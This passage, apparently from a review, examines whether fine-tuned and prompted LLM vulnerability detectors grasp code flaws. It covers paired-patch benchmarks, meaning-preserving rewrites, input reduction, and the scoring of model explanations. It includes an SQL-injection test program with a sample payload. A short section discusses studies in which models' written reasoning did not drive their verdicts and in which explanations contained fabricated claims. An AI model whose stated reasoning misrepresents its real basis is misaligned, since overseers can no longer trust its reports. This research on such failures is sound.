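*Do Fine-Tuned LLMs Understand Vulnerabilities?* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) examines how much a detector's score depends on the choice of safe examples. Its framework, TrapEval, combines about 24,700 vulnerable C and C++ functions with 19,418 safe ones in two datasets. The safe functions are patched versions of the vulnerable ones in one dataset and unrelated functions in the other.

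The researchers fine-tuned five models with roughly 7 to 8 billion parameters on each dataset and tested them on both. The models were Qwen3-8B, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, Llama 3.1 8B and two DeepSeek models. They trained each model either to give only a verdict or to write out its reasoning first. GPT-5.4 wrote the reasoning for the training examples after being given the correct label, the flaw type and the developer's commit message.

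The results for Qwen3-8B, in percent, are typical:

| Safe code in training | Safe code in test | Reasoning | Precision | Recall | FPR | F1 | Recall − FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | Unrelated | no | 82.95 | 84.37 | 22.78 | 83.65 | 61.59 |
| Unrelated | Patches | no | 57.96 | 97.46 | 94.38 | 72.69 | 3.08 |
| Patches | Patches | no | 60.74 | 72.41 | 62.48 | 66.06 | 9.93 |
| Patches | Unrelated | no | 57.48 | 77.06 | 74.86 | 65.85 | 2.20 |
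| Unrelated | Unrelated | yes | 75.04 | 61.22 | 26.73 | 67.43 | 34.49 |
| Unrelated | Patches | yes | 58.62 | 63.42 | 59.70 | 60.92 | 3.72 |
| Patches | Patches | yes | 60.49 | 49.30 | 42.95 | 54.33 | 6.35 |
| Patches | Unrelated | yes | 57.81 | 50.34 | 48.19 | 53.82 | 2.15 |

The model in the first two rows is the same. It separates vulnerable functions from unrelated ones well, but it flags 94% of the patched functions. Its F1 falls only from 84 to 73, which might suggest that it retains much of its skill. To see what 73 is worth, one needs the share of vulnerable samples in the test, π, which follows from the other figures:

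π / (1 − π) = (precision × FPR) / ((1 − precision) × recall) = (0.5796 × 0.9438) / (0.4204 × 0.9746) ≈ 1.335

This gives π ≈ 0.572. A detector that flags everything would then score 2π / (1 + π) ≈ 0.728, slightly more than Qwen3-8B's 0.727. The other four models, trained in the same way, score between 0.724 and 0.729. Huang and colleagues describe such scores as noticeably better than the roughly 0.66 that models trained on patches reach on unrelated code, but a detector could do about as well by flagging everything without reading the code.

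Training on patches gave the best separation of vulnerable and patched functions, at 9.9 points, although its F1 of 66 was below the baseline. *PatchCon* (2026) extends this training by giving pairs extra weight. In TrapEval, however, training on pairs barely helped the model on unrelated code, where the difference between recall and false positive rate was 2.2 points.

An inconsistency in Qwen3-8B's recall weakens the comparison between the first two rows. Huang and colleagues say that both datasets contain the same vulnerable functions, so only the safe code can explain a change in the results. They also ran the models without randomness, so Qwen3-8B should have the same recall on identical vulnerable functions, but its recall was 84% in one test and 97% in the other.

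The two test sets must contain different vulnerable functions, perhaps because the researchers split each dataset into training and test data separately. In that case, about nine in ten vulnerable functions in the paired test would have appeared in the unpaired training data. A model that flagged 99% of the vulnerable functions it had trained on and 84% of new ones would have a recall of 97.5%, the published figure. It would probably also flag patched copies of functions it had memorised, so the 94% false positive rate may overstate the rate on new code. The broader finding doesn't depend on this row, since the models trained and tested on patches also did poorly at distinguishing vulnerable functions from their patched versions.

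### What written reasoning changed

Reasoning lowered the false positive rate on patched code, which Huang and colleagues take as a sign that it reduces reliance on surface patterns. For Llama 3.1 8B trained on unrelated code, the rate fell from 94% to 65%. But recall fell almost as much, from 97% to 69%, which means the model mostly flagged less code, whether vulnerable or patched. The difference between recall and the false positive rate rose only from 2.6 to 4.8 points.

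On unrelated code, reasoning made Qwen3-8B clearly worse, reducing the difference from 62 to 34 points. Huang and colleagues suggest that a model calls the code safe when it fails to build a complete argument for a flaw. The training material may also have contributed, because GPT-5.4 had the verdict in advance and based its explanations partly on a commit message that the smaller model is not given. The smaller model may therefore have learned to imitate the explanations without learning to find the answer.

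The researchers also tested the models on seven kinds of meaning-preserving rewrites, including random names, unreachable code, comments, extra spaces and an unused function. Without reasoning, F1 dropped by 3.86 to 7.21 points. With reasoning, most losses were 1.12 points or less, and one model improved slightly.

This stability means little on patches, because a detector that barely distinguishes vulnerable from safe code has little performance to lose. It is more informative on unrelated code, where the reasoning models did separate the two classes. Even there, individual verdicts may have changed while F1 stayed steady, because changes in opposite directions can cancel out.

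Huang and colleagues also tested whether the models do better when a patch changes more text. They measured the similarity of each pair with CodeBLEU, which compares wording, syntax trees and data flow. Without reasoning, Qwen3-8B's accuracy was 54% on the most similar pairs and 64% on the least similar ones. Similarity was only weakly linked to whether individual verdicts were correct, with rank correlations between −0.03 and −0.07 across the five models. They found no statistically detectable link with reasoning, but those models' scores were so low throughout that they had little room to vary with similarity.

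This is weak evidence of a shortcut. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that pairs with smaller differences are harder for any classifier, including a human expert. A larger patch may also contain a more obvious safety check, so a model that correctly analyzed the repair would show the same pattern.

Another model, Qwen3.5-plus, compared each faulty explanation with GPT-5.4's to identify the errors in the written reasoning. After Qwen2.5-Coder was trained on unrelated code, its false alarms on patches differed most from its misses in errors about the order and conditions in which code runs, which made up 32% of the false alarms but only 6% of the misses. Mistakes about library functions made up 18% and 5%, respectively. Misreading a condition could plausibly lead a model to overlook a repair that consists of an `if` statement, but all these categories depend on one model's interpretation of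 another's text.

### A repaired function in FreeBSD

Larger models show the same weakness in a small test by Fort. He had reported that eight models all found a flaw in a function from the FreeBSD operating system that copies network data into a fixed amount of memory without checking the length. A reader pointed out that GPT-OSS-20b also reported a flaw in the patched version, which adds the check. Fort then gave both versions to six models, three times each.

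All six models found the flaw in the original function in all three runs. GPT-OSS-120b correctly cleared the patched version in all three, Qwen3 32B in two and Codestral 2508 in one. GPT-OSS-20b, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek R1 wrongly flagged it every time. In total, the models judged the patched version correctly in 6 of 18 runs.

The most common argument for a remaining flaw was that the length could be negative and so pass the check. FreeBSD declares the length as an unsigned number, which cannot be negative. That declaration is in another file, but the models could have rejected the argument from the function alone, because the check compares the length with an unsigned value. In that comparison, C would convert a negative length to a very large positive number, which would fail the check.

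The test covered only one function, and Fort thinks his prompt may have nudged the models towards finding flaws. The test does show that GPT-OSS-120b can respond to a repair, although it had failed on the three-item list that GPT-OSS-20b handled correctly.

### Pairs that one function cannot settle

Some errors in paired tests may come from the test rather than the model. Whether the unpatched `copy_name` is dangerous depends on its callers. If every caller limits the length of the text first, nobody can exploit the function, and a model that labels both versions safe is right even though the test counts a miss. Ding and colleagues concede that judging a function by itself "may be asking an impossible question". Cichoń and Dmitruk did not measure how well people do on their pairs, so it is unclear what score to expect from a competent reviewer.

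Some labels are also wrong. Ding and colleagues checked samples of 50 vulnerable functions by hand and found that PrimeVul's two labelling methods were right in 86% and 92% of cases. The labels in two other collections that TrapEval draws on were only 60% and 52% accurate.

Wrong labels lower the best possible score, but not enough to explain the results. Suppose the original function was never vulnerable in 40% of pairs. A perfect detector would call both versions safe in those pairs and get the others right, so its recall would be 60% and its false positive rate 0. That 60-point difference is far above the 2 to 11 points that the TrapEval models reach on patches.

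### Newer models with access to the whole project

Pinzger and colleagues partly addressed the problem of missing context by letting models search the surrounding project. They tested 200 pairs from PrimeVul, after replacing four whose vulnerable function contained no exploitable statement. In their system, SBVUL, one agent lists suspicious statements and a second investigates each one. The system flags a function if the second agent confirms at least one statement. The table gives the percentage of pairs with each outcome.

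| Model | Both right | Both called vulnerable | Both called safe | Reversed | Right − reversed | Right, lenient rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, very high effort | 42.0 | 51.5 | 4.0 | 2.5 | 39.5 | 75.5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, medium effort | 39.0 | 49.5 | 9.0 | 2.5 | 36.5 | 67.5 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 29.5 | 54.0 | 10.0 | 6.5 | 23.0 | 57.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 26.0 | 32.5 | 37.0 | 4.5 | 21.5 | 42.5 |
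| Qwen 3.8, 27B | 23.5 | 18.0 | 53.5 | 5.0 | 18.5 | 27.0 |

These results are much better than those of slightly older models that saw only the function. On a different sample of 200 PrimeVul pairs, Cichoń and Dmitruk found that Claude Opus 4.8 got 9% right and reversed 4%, while Grok 4.3 got 18% right and reversed 4%. The improvement could come from better models, access to the project or the two-agent procedure, because all three changed at once. Access alone does not explain Opus 5.5's lead, since at medium effort it used its search tools only about 2 to 5 times per function in each phase, compared with 25 to 33 times for DeepSeek.

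Opus 5.5 still flagged 54% of the patched functions at very high effort. Under the lenient rule, the model must explain the original flaw correctly, but an alarm on the patched version counts as wrong only if it points to the flaw that the patch fixed. This raises the share of correct pairs from 42% (84 pairs) to 75.5% (151 pairs). In at least 67 pairs, therefore, the model flagged the patched function for something other than the original flaw, which it had correctly identified in the unpatched version.

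Those other complaints may be false alarms or real flaws that nobody has recorded, and Pinzger and colleagues did not check which. The stricter score matters more to a developer who has to investigate every alarm, unless many of the complaints turn out to be justified. The lenient score is a better measure of whether a model notices that a repair closes a flaw, and it suggests that Opus 5.5 usually does.

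Some caution is necessary because most of the flaws date from 2021 and 2022, and the models' training data may have described them. Opus 5.5 also drafted the list of exploitable statements, and Sonnet 5.5 judged the explanations. But two of the researchers checked the list by hand, and using DeepSeek as the judge for the two Claude models changed their counts of correctly identified statements by at most four.

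Checking explanations also helps correct for lucky verdicts. In Cichoń and Dmitruk's test on PrimeVul, Qwen3-8B got 17% of pairs right, almost twice as many as Opus 4.8, but it also reversed 11%, as would be expected if many of its verdicts were close to guesses. *From SFT to RL* (2026) had a judge compare each explanation with the actual flaw. Cichoń and Dmitruk report that DeepSeek-V3.1 got 22.5% of pairs right under that rule, while the much smaller Qwen3-4B got only 7.5%. In SBVUL, Opus 5.5 at very high effort got 84 pairs right and correctly located and explained the flaw in 73 of them.

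A paired test contains as many vulnerable functions as safe ones, whereas in real code most functions are safe. Pinzger and colleagues calculate that if 3% of functions were vulnerable and the error rates stayed the same, a developer would have to inspect about 20 flagged functions to find one that was vulnerable. The error rates might well be lower on ordinary functions, which differ more from vulnerable functions than patched ones do, but the researchers have not yet tested SBVUL on ordinary functions.

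## Tests that rewrite the code

Paired tests depend on the repairs that programmers happened to make, and one repair often changes several things. Researchers who edit the programs themselves can control exactly what changes. The detector's verdict should stay the same after a rewrite that preserves the program's meaning, such as a change of layout, and should reverse after an edit that changes the data flow, such as removing a sanitizer.

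Each kind of edit yields a score, calculated on programs that the detector judged correctly before the edit:

- *Stability* is the share of meaning-preserving rewrites after which the verdict stays the same.
- *Responsiveness* is the share of flow-changing edits after which the verdict changes.

The table shows both for five imaginary detectors. The flow-changing edits here leave the source and the sink in place, as the line `name = "guest"` does.

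| Detector | Stability | Responsiveness | Sum − 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags everything | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Flags any program with a source and a sink | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Tosses a coin | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Reverses its verdict whenever the text changes | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Follows the data | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The last column shows how much more often the verdict changes when it should than when it shouldn't. It is zero for any detector that ignores the code. If such a detector flags programs with probability p, then after flagging a vulnerable program it flags the edited version with probability p, whatever the edit. Its stability is therefore p and its responsiveness 1 − p.

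Some flow-changing edits can't show whether a detector follows the data. Replacing `request.args["name"]` with a constant also removes the words that identify the source, and deleting a sanitizer removes its name. A detector that only matches those words would respond correctly to both edits.

### Three studies from 2023

In November 2023, Imgrund, Ganz and colleagues, in *Broken Promises*, tested detectors trained on BigVul on increasingly altered code. They reformatted the test functions, then also removed comments and renamed variables, and finally used an obfuscator that renames functions and adds unneeded statements. The table gives balanced accuracy in percent, where guessing scores 50.

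| Detector | Original | Reformatted | Also renamed, no comments | Obfuscated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeT5+ | 94.6 | 59.2 | 50.7 | 53.6 |
| LineVul | 93.1 | 59.0 | 50.4 | 52.1 |
| ReVeal | 63.6 | 63.5 | 62.3 | 50.5 |

Reformatting alone removes most of the two text-based detectors' apparent ability to find vulnerabilities. A likely reason is that they relied on stray spaces, which Bian and colleagues later found in BigVul's vulnerable functions and which an automatic formatter deletes. ReVeal works on a graph of the parsed code, which contains no layout, so its stability under reformatting is little evidence of how well it captures what programs do.

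Imgrund and colleagues summarise the loss as a *confounding effect*:

c = (Σₐ P(a) · M(a) − M₀) / M₀

M₀ is the score on the original code, and M(a) is the score on variant a. The weight P(a) is larger for variants to which a code-writing language model assigns a higher probability. For LineVul, the weighted average is 58.7, so c is (58.7 − 93.1) / 93.1, or −37%. The weighting seems to contain an error, because ReVeal's weighted average of 64.2 is higher than its score on any variant, so the scores on individual variants are safer to use. They are also a better guide to LineVul's performance on other code than its original score of 93%, since it scored 50% on functions from Chromium and Debian.

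One possible fix is to train on rewritten code. Risse and Böhme (2023) tested this in *Uncovering the Limits of Machine Learning for Automatic Vulnerability Detection*, published at the USENIX Security conference in 2024. They fine-tuned six small models, including CodeBERT and UniXcoder, and used eleven kinds of rewrite. For each kind, they tested the models on rewritten functions after training them on the original code, on code rewritten in the same way, and on code rewritten in a different way. The table gives the average change, in percentage points, relative to training and testing on the original code.

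| Rewritten code | Devign: accuracy | VulDeePecker: F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Test functions only | −2.5 | −4.3 |
| Training and test functions, same rewrite | −0.7 | −0.8 |
| Training and test functions, different rewrites | −3.2 | −5.9 |

Training on a rewrite mostly restores performance on that rewrite, but the improvement does not carry over to others. The models seem to learn to ignore only the particular change they were trained on. Training on a random mixture of rewrites helped somewhat with a rewrite left out of the mixture, but did not restore the original score.

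On Devign, the models averaged 65.7% accuracy on the original code, and calling every function safe would score about 54%, so a drop of 2.5 points is over a fifth of their advantage over that baseline. Risse and Böhme took each model's best score over ten rounds of training, apparently separately for each test. If so, the round that did best on the original code can't have scored higher than the reported figure on the rewritten code and may have scored lower, so the real losses may be larger.

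Some rewrites lowered accuracy far more than average. Adding a function that does nothing, and a call to it, lowered accuracy on Devign by 1.8 to 18.1 points, depending on the model. Renaming the parameters or the function lowered it by about one point or less.

Risse and Böhme also tested responsiveness, using security patches as edits that reverse the correct verdict. Models trained on Devign classified an average of 43% of vulnerable and patched functions correctly, and CodeBERT only 29%. A model that gave both versions of each function the same verdict would score 50%, so some of the models changed their verdicts in the wrong direction. This fits the length shortcut, because patched functions are usually longer. But the researchers extracted the patched functions from the projects, so layout differences from the original dataset could have the same effect.

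Prompted models need no training on labelled functions, so they cannot learn a dataset's stray spaces in this way. In *LLMs Cannot Reliably Identify and Reason About Security Vulnerabilities (Yet?)*, Ullah, Han and colleagues (2023) tested eight of them, including GPT-4. Their framework, SecLLMHolmes, contains 48 handwritten programs, 30 excerpts from real projects and 150 rewritten programs. Of the rewritten ones, 84 have simple changes such as random names or extra spaces. The other 66 contain misleading names or library calls. For instance, a vulnerable program may call a sanitizing function in a way that leaves the flaw in place.

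According to the study's summary, changing names and library functions can make GPT-4 answer incorrectly in 17% of cases and Google's PaLM 2 in 26%. The detailed counts depend heavily on the prompt. The table shows how many rewritten programs GPT-4 misjudged after judging the original correctly.

| Prompt for GPT-4 | Simple rewrites (of 84) | Misleading rewrites (of 66) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 0 | 5 |
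| Role of a security expert, step by step | 12 | 3 |
| Worked examples, step by step | 0 | 10 |

With worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4 appeared perfectly robust to simple rewrites but made ten errors on misleading ones. Five of those errors came from the nine programs with an ineffective sanitizer. GPT-4 apparently treated the sanitizer's presence as evidence of safety without analyzing what it did.

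Code Llama 34B shows that a model can look stable because it gives nearly the same answer for every program. With the plain question, it kept all its correct verdicts on the 84 simple rewrites. But in a separate experiment with the same question, it flagged both the vulnerable and the repaired version of two programs in all ten runs. Its answers did sometimes change, and it lost nine correct verdicts on twelve programs in which a function's name labeled it as not vulnerable.

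### Are stronger models steadier?

Studies from 2025 still found that detectors were brittle. *Revisiting Pre-trained Language Models for Vulnerability Detection* (Li, Qi and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 models with up to 34 billion parameters. Most did worse on vulnerable code that had been rewritten, though most handled code fairly well when placeholders replaced the names. The six models in *SoK* were also brittle.

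Leading models do much better, at least on short programs. Renaming barely affected the agents that Honarvar and colleagues tested on small Python security challenges, and most single kinds of inserted code did little harm either:

| Inserted code | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 98.0% |
| Comments | 97.0% |
| Unneeded conditions | 95.1% |
| Unneeded functions | 94.3% |
| Unneeded loops | 88.5% |
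| All four kinds | 64.0% |

If each kind of insertion reduced the success rate by the same proportion as it did alone, all four together would give

0.980 × (0.970/0.980) × (0.951/0.980) × (0.943/0.980) × (0.885/0.980) ≈ 0.82

The actual rate was 64%, even though the researchers limited each kind of insertion to keep the combined version about as long as a version with only one kind. Mixed insertions are therefore harder to handle than the separate results suggest. The agents made almost twice as many tool calls on these programs, up from 4,440 to 8,776. Raising the reasoning setting made little difference.

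These results probably overstate the agents' abilities, because the researchers chose challenges that earlier models could solve reliably. Zhu and colleagues found that renaming hurt performance far more in large C and C++ projects. Both studies also measure whether an agent can exploit a known flaw, not whether it can judge if a flaw exists.

Stronger models seem steadier when a short program has a single cosmetic edit, but less so when edits accumulate or the agent has to search a large project. None of these studies tested models from 2023 and 2026 on the same rewrites, so the size of the improvement is unknown. None reports both stability and responsiveness for a leading model on the same programs.

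### Deleting code while the verdict holds

A detector can classify code correctly for the wrong reason. Imgrund and colleagues describe a PHP function, written in C, that converts a variable without checking its type. LineVul correctly flagged the function, but its attention was highest on a harmless line that creates a matrix of numbers. In the training data, the tokens `float`, `{{` and `}}` occurred together in 198 vulnerable functions and 67 safe ones. LineVul classified the function as safe after a small rewrite that left the flaw in place.

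*Input reduction* tests directly whether a detector needs the flaw to reach its verdict. It starts with a vulnerable program that the detector flags and repeats three steps:

1. Delete a statement.
2. Run the detector again.
3. Keep the deletion if the detector still flags the program, and undo it otherwise.

The procedure stops when the detector no longer flags the program after any further deletion. The researcher then checks whether the flaw is still in what remains. For the four-line SQL program, the possible results include:

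| What remains | Likely interpretation |
|---|---|
| Nothing | The detector flags everything |
| Only the database call | The sink is enough |
| The request and the database call | A source and a sink are enough, connected or not |
| The request, the query and the database call | The detector needs the whole flow, or at least a word from each line |

One test deletes lines from a flawed program for as long as the detector still raises an alarm, then checks whether the flaw is still there. If the flaw is gone, the detector did not need it to raise the alarm. If the flaw remains, that is weaker evidence of understanding, because the detector may need the flawed lines only for their keywords. The result can also depend on which lines are deleted first, since a program may contain several cues that are each enough to trigger the alarm.

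Deletion can also leave code that would worry a competent reviewer. When only `db.execute(query)` remains, a reviewer can't see where `query` comes from, so flagging it may be reasonable. Replacing the request with a visible constant avoids this problem because the program is then complete and can be shown to be safe.

When a model's answers vary, the procedure also tends to find accidental alarms. If a model wrongly flags safe fragments 5% of the time, the chance of at least one such alarm in 14 independent attempts is 1 − 0.95¹⁴, or about 51%. The procedure would keep the deletion that triggered the alarm and continue from a fragment the model normally calls safe. Repeating each check several times makes this less likely.

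### Other reasons for a changed verdict

A changed verdict is evidence of a shortcut only if the rewrite preserved the program's behaviour. No algorithm can confirm this for every pair of programs, so researchers use only simple edits and test the results. Honarvar and colleagues ran each challenge's known solution on every rewritten version. *Beyond True or False* (2026) used programs from the Juliet collection because automatic edits to real projects can easily alter a flaw. The study also locked the lines that cause the flaw against editing, compiled the 100 rewritten programs and checked them by hand. Locking makes the labels more reliable, but the test then cannot show whether a detector depends on the wording of those lines.

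Even a simple edit can have side effects. Risse and Böhme's rewrites include reordering a function's parameters, which breaks existing calls to the function unless their arguments are reordered too. Imgrund and colleagues' obfuscator renames functions. If these include called functions whose code is not shown, the renaming removes evidence that both a model and a human reviewer would need.

Rewritten code can also confuse a model simply because it looks strange. Risse and Böhme checked for this with cross-entropy, a measure of how surprising a language model finds a text:

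H = −(1/n) · Σᵢ log P(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁)

Here, t₁ to tₙ are the tokens of the code. By this measure, their rewrites did not make the code less natural. That is reassuring about single edits but less so about heavy obfuscation, where a poor score may be due more to unfamiliar code than to shortcuts.

Memorisation is another possible cause. The survey *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026) reports that De Koning and colleagues found larger performance drops when the code was rewritten in program-repair models that showed signs of having been trained on the benchmark. A large drop may therefore mean that memorisation inflated the original score.

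A model's answers can also change from run to run without any edit. Ullah and colleagues gave GPT-4 the same vulnerable C program ten times with its temperature, the setting that controls randomness, at zero. With one prompt, it found the flaw in only four of the ten runs. If a researcher kept this program in a rewriting test after a lucky correct verdict, a second run on the unchanged code would be wrong about 60% of the time. The right comparison is therefore

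effect of the rewrite = change rate after rewriting − change rate after a plain rerun

Rewrites may also change how readily a model flags any code, vulnerable or not. In Risse and Böhme's experiment on Devign, training and testing on different rewrites raised recall by an average of 2.3 points and the false positive rate by 5.3. Testing only vulnerable functions would have shown an improvement, so researchers need to test each rewrite on safe programs as well.

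Some rewrites do not apply to every program. Removing comments changes nothing in a function that has none, so counting the unchanged verdict as a success makes the detector look more stable than it is. *Semantic-Preserving Transformations as Mutation Operators* (2025) therefore examines how often each rewrite can be applied and how it affects predictions.

### A protocol for one injection flaw

The following test combines both kinds of edit. It starts from a vulnerable program that reads two values from a web request but uses only one of them in the query:

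```
name  = request.args["name"]
city  = request.args["city"]
query = "SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = '" + name + "'"
rows  = db.execute(query)
return rows
```

The detector has to classify each of six variants as vulnerable to SQL injection or not. Variants E and F include the code of `escape_sql`, which correctly escapes text for this query and database.

| Variant | Edit to the starting program | Correct verdict |
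|---|---|---|
| A | Replace all variable names with `v1` to `v4` | vulnerable |
| B | Add `name = "guest"` just before the query | safe |
| C | Add `name = "guest"` at the very top | vulnerable |
| D | Make the edit in B and replace the variable names | safe |
| E | Add `name = escape_sql(name)` just before the query | safe |
| F | Add `city = escape_sql(city)` just before the query | vulnerable |

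Running the programs confirms the labels. Passing `x' OR 'a'='a` as `name` returns every user in A, C and F, but not in B, D or E. Half of the variants are safe, so a detector that flags every variant is right on only half of them.

A, C and F measure stability, because their edits do not affect the query the program sends. B and E measure responsiveness. Comparing D with B shows whether renaming changes the verdict on a safe program. B and C contain the same lines, and E and F differ only in which variable the program escapes, so a detector that only counts keywords cannot tell the programs in either pair apart.

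Different shortcuts produce different errors. In this table, V stands for vulnerable and S for safe:

| Likely behaviour | A | B | C | D | E | F | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the data | V | S | V | S | S | V | 6 |
| Flags everything, or any source with a sink | V | V | V | V | V | V | 3 |
| Treats any constant assignment as a repair | V | S | S | S | V | V | 4 |
| Treats any escaping call as a repair | V | V | V | V | S | S | 3 |
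| Treats either of these as a repair | V | S | S | S | S | S | 4 |
| Recognises the flaw only with familiar names | S | S | V | S | S | V | 5 |

The pattern of right and wrong answers is more informative than the total score. A detector that depends on familiar names gets five of the six programs right, and its one error reveals that dependence. Adding a program without a database call can distinguish a detector that flags everything from one that looks for a source and a sink.

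Each variant and the unedited program should go to the model about ten times, in separate conversations, to show how much its answers vary between runs. One program is too few, because a detector that guesses at random between two answers gets all six variants right once in 64 attempts on average. Testing twenty different flaws, each with its own six variants, would be much more convincing, since random guessing would get all six right for an average of only 0.3 flaws out of the twenty. For leading models, the request, the escaping function and the database call should also be in different files of a real project, because a program of a few lines is probably too easy.

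## What stated reasoning and internal activity reveal

*Beyond True or False* gives an example of a correct verdict with a wrong explanation. A real C function copies a network address with `strncpy` and can read beyond the memory that holds the address. Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly called the function vulnerable, but it described the faulty use of `strncpy` as "good practice" and blamed a later call to `sprintf`, so a developer who followed its explanation would repair the wrong line.

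Researchers can find such cases by scoring the explanation a model writes or by examining the network's internal activity while it processes the code.

### Scoring the explanation

The study tested ten models from 2025 or earlier on 114 real flaws and their repaired versions. Each model received the function with its surrounding code and had to give a verdict and a root cause. GPT-5 then judged whether that root cause matched a reference, which GPT-5 had usually drafted from bug reports, commits and developers' discussions. Using the same model for both tasks is a risk, but human checks mostly supported its work. Two researchers worked out 100 of the root causes without seeing GPT-5's version and agreed with it every time. In a sample of GPT-5's judgements, 1.5% of the matches and 9% of the mismatches were wrong.

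The models named the wrong root cause in 725 of 2,394 correct verdicts (30.3%). The share was 34.6% with a basic prompt and 26.1% with a guided prompt that named the type of flaw. At least 114 of the correct verdicts must be about repaired functions, because the models gave only 2,280 answers about vulnerable ones. The scoring rules do not cover explanations for correct "safe" verdicts, so the share of wrong causes among functions correctly flagged as vulnerable is probably above 30.3%.

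The researchers also calculated a stricter F1 that counts a flaw as found only if the model names the right cause. Grok 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 scored 60 to 65% on ordinary F1, slightly below the 67% for flagging everything, and about 29 to 50% on the stricter version. Llama 3.1 8B flagged over 80% of the vulnerable functions but named the right cause in fewer than 10%.

A mismatch isn't always a mistake, since a function can have a second flaw that the reference leaves out. Sun and Meng also count a plausible but different flaw as wrong. To see what goes wrong in the explanations themselves, the researchers behind *Beyond True or False* read 400 of them and sorted the errors into twelve types:

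| Stage | Errors |
|---|---|
| Choosing what to examine | Concentrates on code unrelated to the flaw |
| Reading the code | Loses track of data or misses a sanitizer; misjudges which branches or loops run; misreads an operation within a function; misreads what happens across functions |
| Drawing a conclusion | Ignores a check that refutes the claim; takes a superficial feature for the cause; starts from a false assumption; contradicts itself |
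| Writing the answer | Invents variables or calls; constructs a far-fetched attack; pads the answer with generic remarks |

GPT-5 then classified all 2,846 wrong explanations. Misread code and faulty conclusions were the most common errors for every model, while invented code was less common. One error often led to another, as when a model misread a condition and then based a causal claim on that misreading.

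### Explanations of rewritten code

A model that identifies the right cause may still depend on familiar-looking code, so the same study also scored explanations for its 100 Juliet programs before and after rewrites such as renaming and inserting dead code. The table gives the stricter F1 for five of the models and the average over all ten.

| Model | Basic prompt: original | Basic prompt: rewritten | Guided prompt: original | Guided prompt: rewritten |
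|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.1 | 22.9 | 96.0 | 80.0 |
| Grok 4 | 69.2 | 23.6 | 92.8 | 72.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 75.0 | 57.8 | 86.7 | 71.1 |
| QwQ-32B | 89.1 | 72.1 | 88.7 | 65.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 40.0 | 24.1 | 51.5 | 57.8 |
| Average of ten models | 53.5 | 26.8 | 62.0 | 47.5 |

The study reports average drops of 26.7% and 14.5%. These are percentage points, so the models lost half of their score with the basic prompt and just under a quarter with the guided prompt.

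The researchers attribute the drop to reliance on irrelevant syntax, but Gemini 2.5 Pro's results suggest this is only part of the explanation. On the same rewritten programs, it scored 23 with the basic prompt and 80 with the guided one, so it could usually identify the flaw once told which type to look for. When asked an open question, a model can name some other oddity in the cluttered code, which is scored as wrong.

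Under the guided prompt, Claude Sonnet 4's recall rose from 52 to 79%, apparently because it recognised that the edits had been inserted. It also raised more false alarms, and its precision fell from 51 to 46%. The recall figures imply that the original set had 50 vulnerable programs and the rewritten set 52, but a difference of two programs cannot explain drops of this size.

### Newer models and finer checks

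Hu, Ahir and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning*, studied newer models on use-after-free flaws (CWE-416), where a program keeps using memory it has already released. Two security experts read the explanations that GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Sonnet-5 and Gemma 4 26B wrote for 64 pairs of C functions. Between 19% and 34% of each model's answers relied on claims about code or conventions the model had not seen. Sonnet-5 also cited outside knowledge, such as a catalogued flaw, in 44% of its answers, and 61% of these claims were wrong. The abstract says that about 60% of correct verdicts came with fabricated or unverifiable claims, but the detailed results suggest a lower share for most models.

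Hu and colleagues then had six models fill in a form that lists each pointer, each operation on it and whether its memory is in use or released. Because the form has fixed fields, a program can compare most of it with the code. Errors were as common in forms with correct verdicts as in forms with wrong ones. For example, 39% of the forms in each group contained a wrong change of state. Hu and colleagues conclude that models are often right for the wrong reasons.

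Alternatively, many of these errors may not have affected the verdict. A model that leaves an irrelevant pointer off the form makes an error by this standard but may still have found the flaw. If the form recorded the reasoning that produced the verdicts, one would expect at least some link between errors and wrong verdicts.

The paired results are better evidence of surface patterns. In 28% of 777 pairs, the forms for both the vulnerable and the repaired versions contained a wrong change of state. Independent errors would have produced this result in about 15% of pairs. The models' mistakes therefore depended partly on code that the repair had not changed.

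Language models can also be poor graders of free-form explanations. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave a jury of three OpenAI models the code, another model's analysis and the reference answer, and had it label each analysis correct, partially correct or incorrect. The jury's labels were right for about 42% of the analyses by DeepSeek-14B, an open reasoning model. Labelling every analysis correct would have been right for 53%.

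In one case the jury unanimously accepted the false claim that a hidden null character, which marks the end of a text in C, would make a program reserve too little memory. The function that measures the text and the functions that copy it all stop at that character, so the measured length matches what is copied. GPT-5's task in *Beyond True or False* was probably easier, because it only had to decide whether two short descriptions of a cause agreed.

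### When the explanation is not the cause of the verdict

An accurate explanation of a flaw may not describe how the model reached its verdict. The model could label code "vulnerable" because of familiar keywords and then explain the flaw correctly, and scoring the explanation's text cannot reveal this.

Editing a model's written reasoning can show whether its verdict depends on that reasoning. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes experiments on Claude models in which researchers cut the written reasoning short, inserted mistakes or reworded it, and then observed the answer. In the SQL example, a researcher could change reasoning that says `escape_sql` cleans `name` to say it cleans `city`, then let the model continue. If the verdict stays the same, it did not depend on that step. If the verdict changes, the step mattered, though the model may still have produced it by matching patterns.

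### Attention and probes

Researchers with access to a model's parameters can look for causes inside the network. As the model processes code, each layer represents every token as a list of numbers, called *activations*. Early studies examined which tokens had the most influence and what information the activations contained.

Steenhoek, Sharmin and colleagues (2023), in *Do Language Models Learn Semantics of Code?*, examined CodeBERT, LineVul, UniXcoder and CodeT5 after fine-tuning. They used attention, which is the weight a model gives to other tokens when it processes one, and attribution, which estimates each token's influence on the verdict. They compared the highest-ranked tokens M with the tokens B that belong to a possible bug:

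overlap = |M ∩ B| / |M ∪ B|

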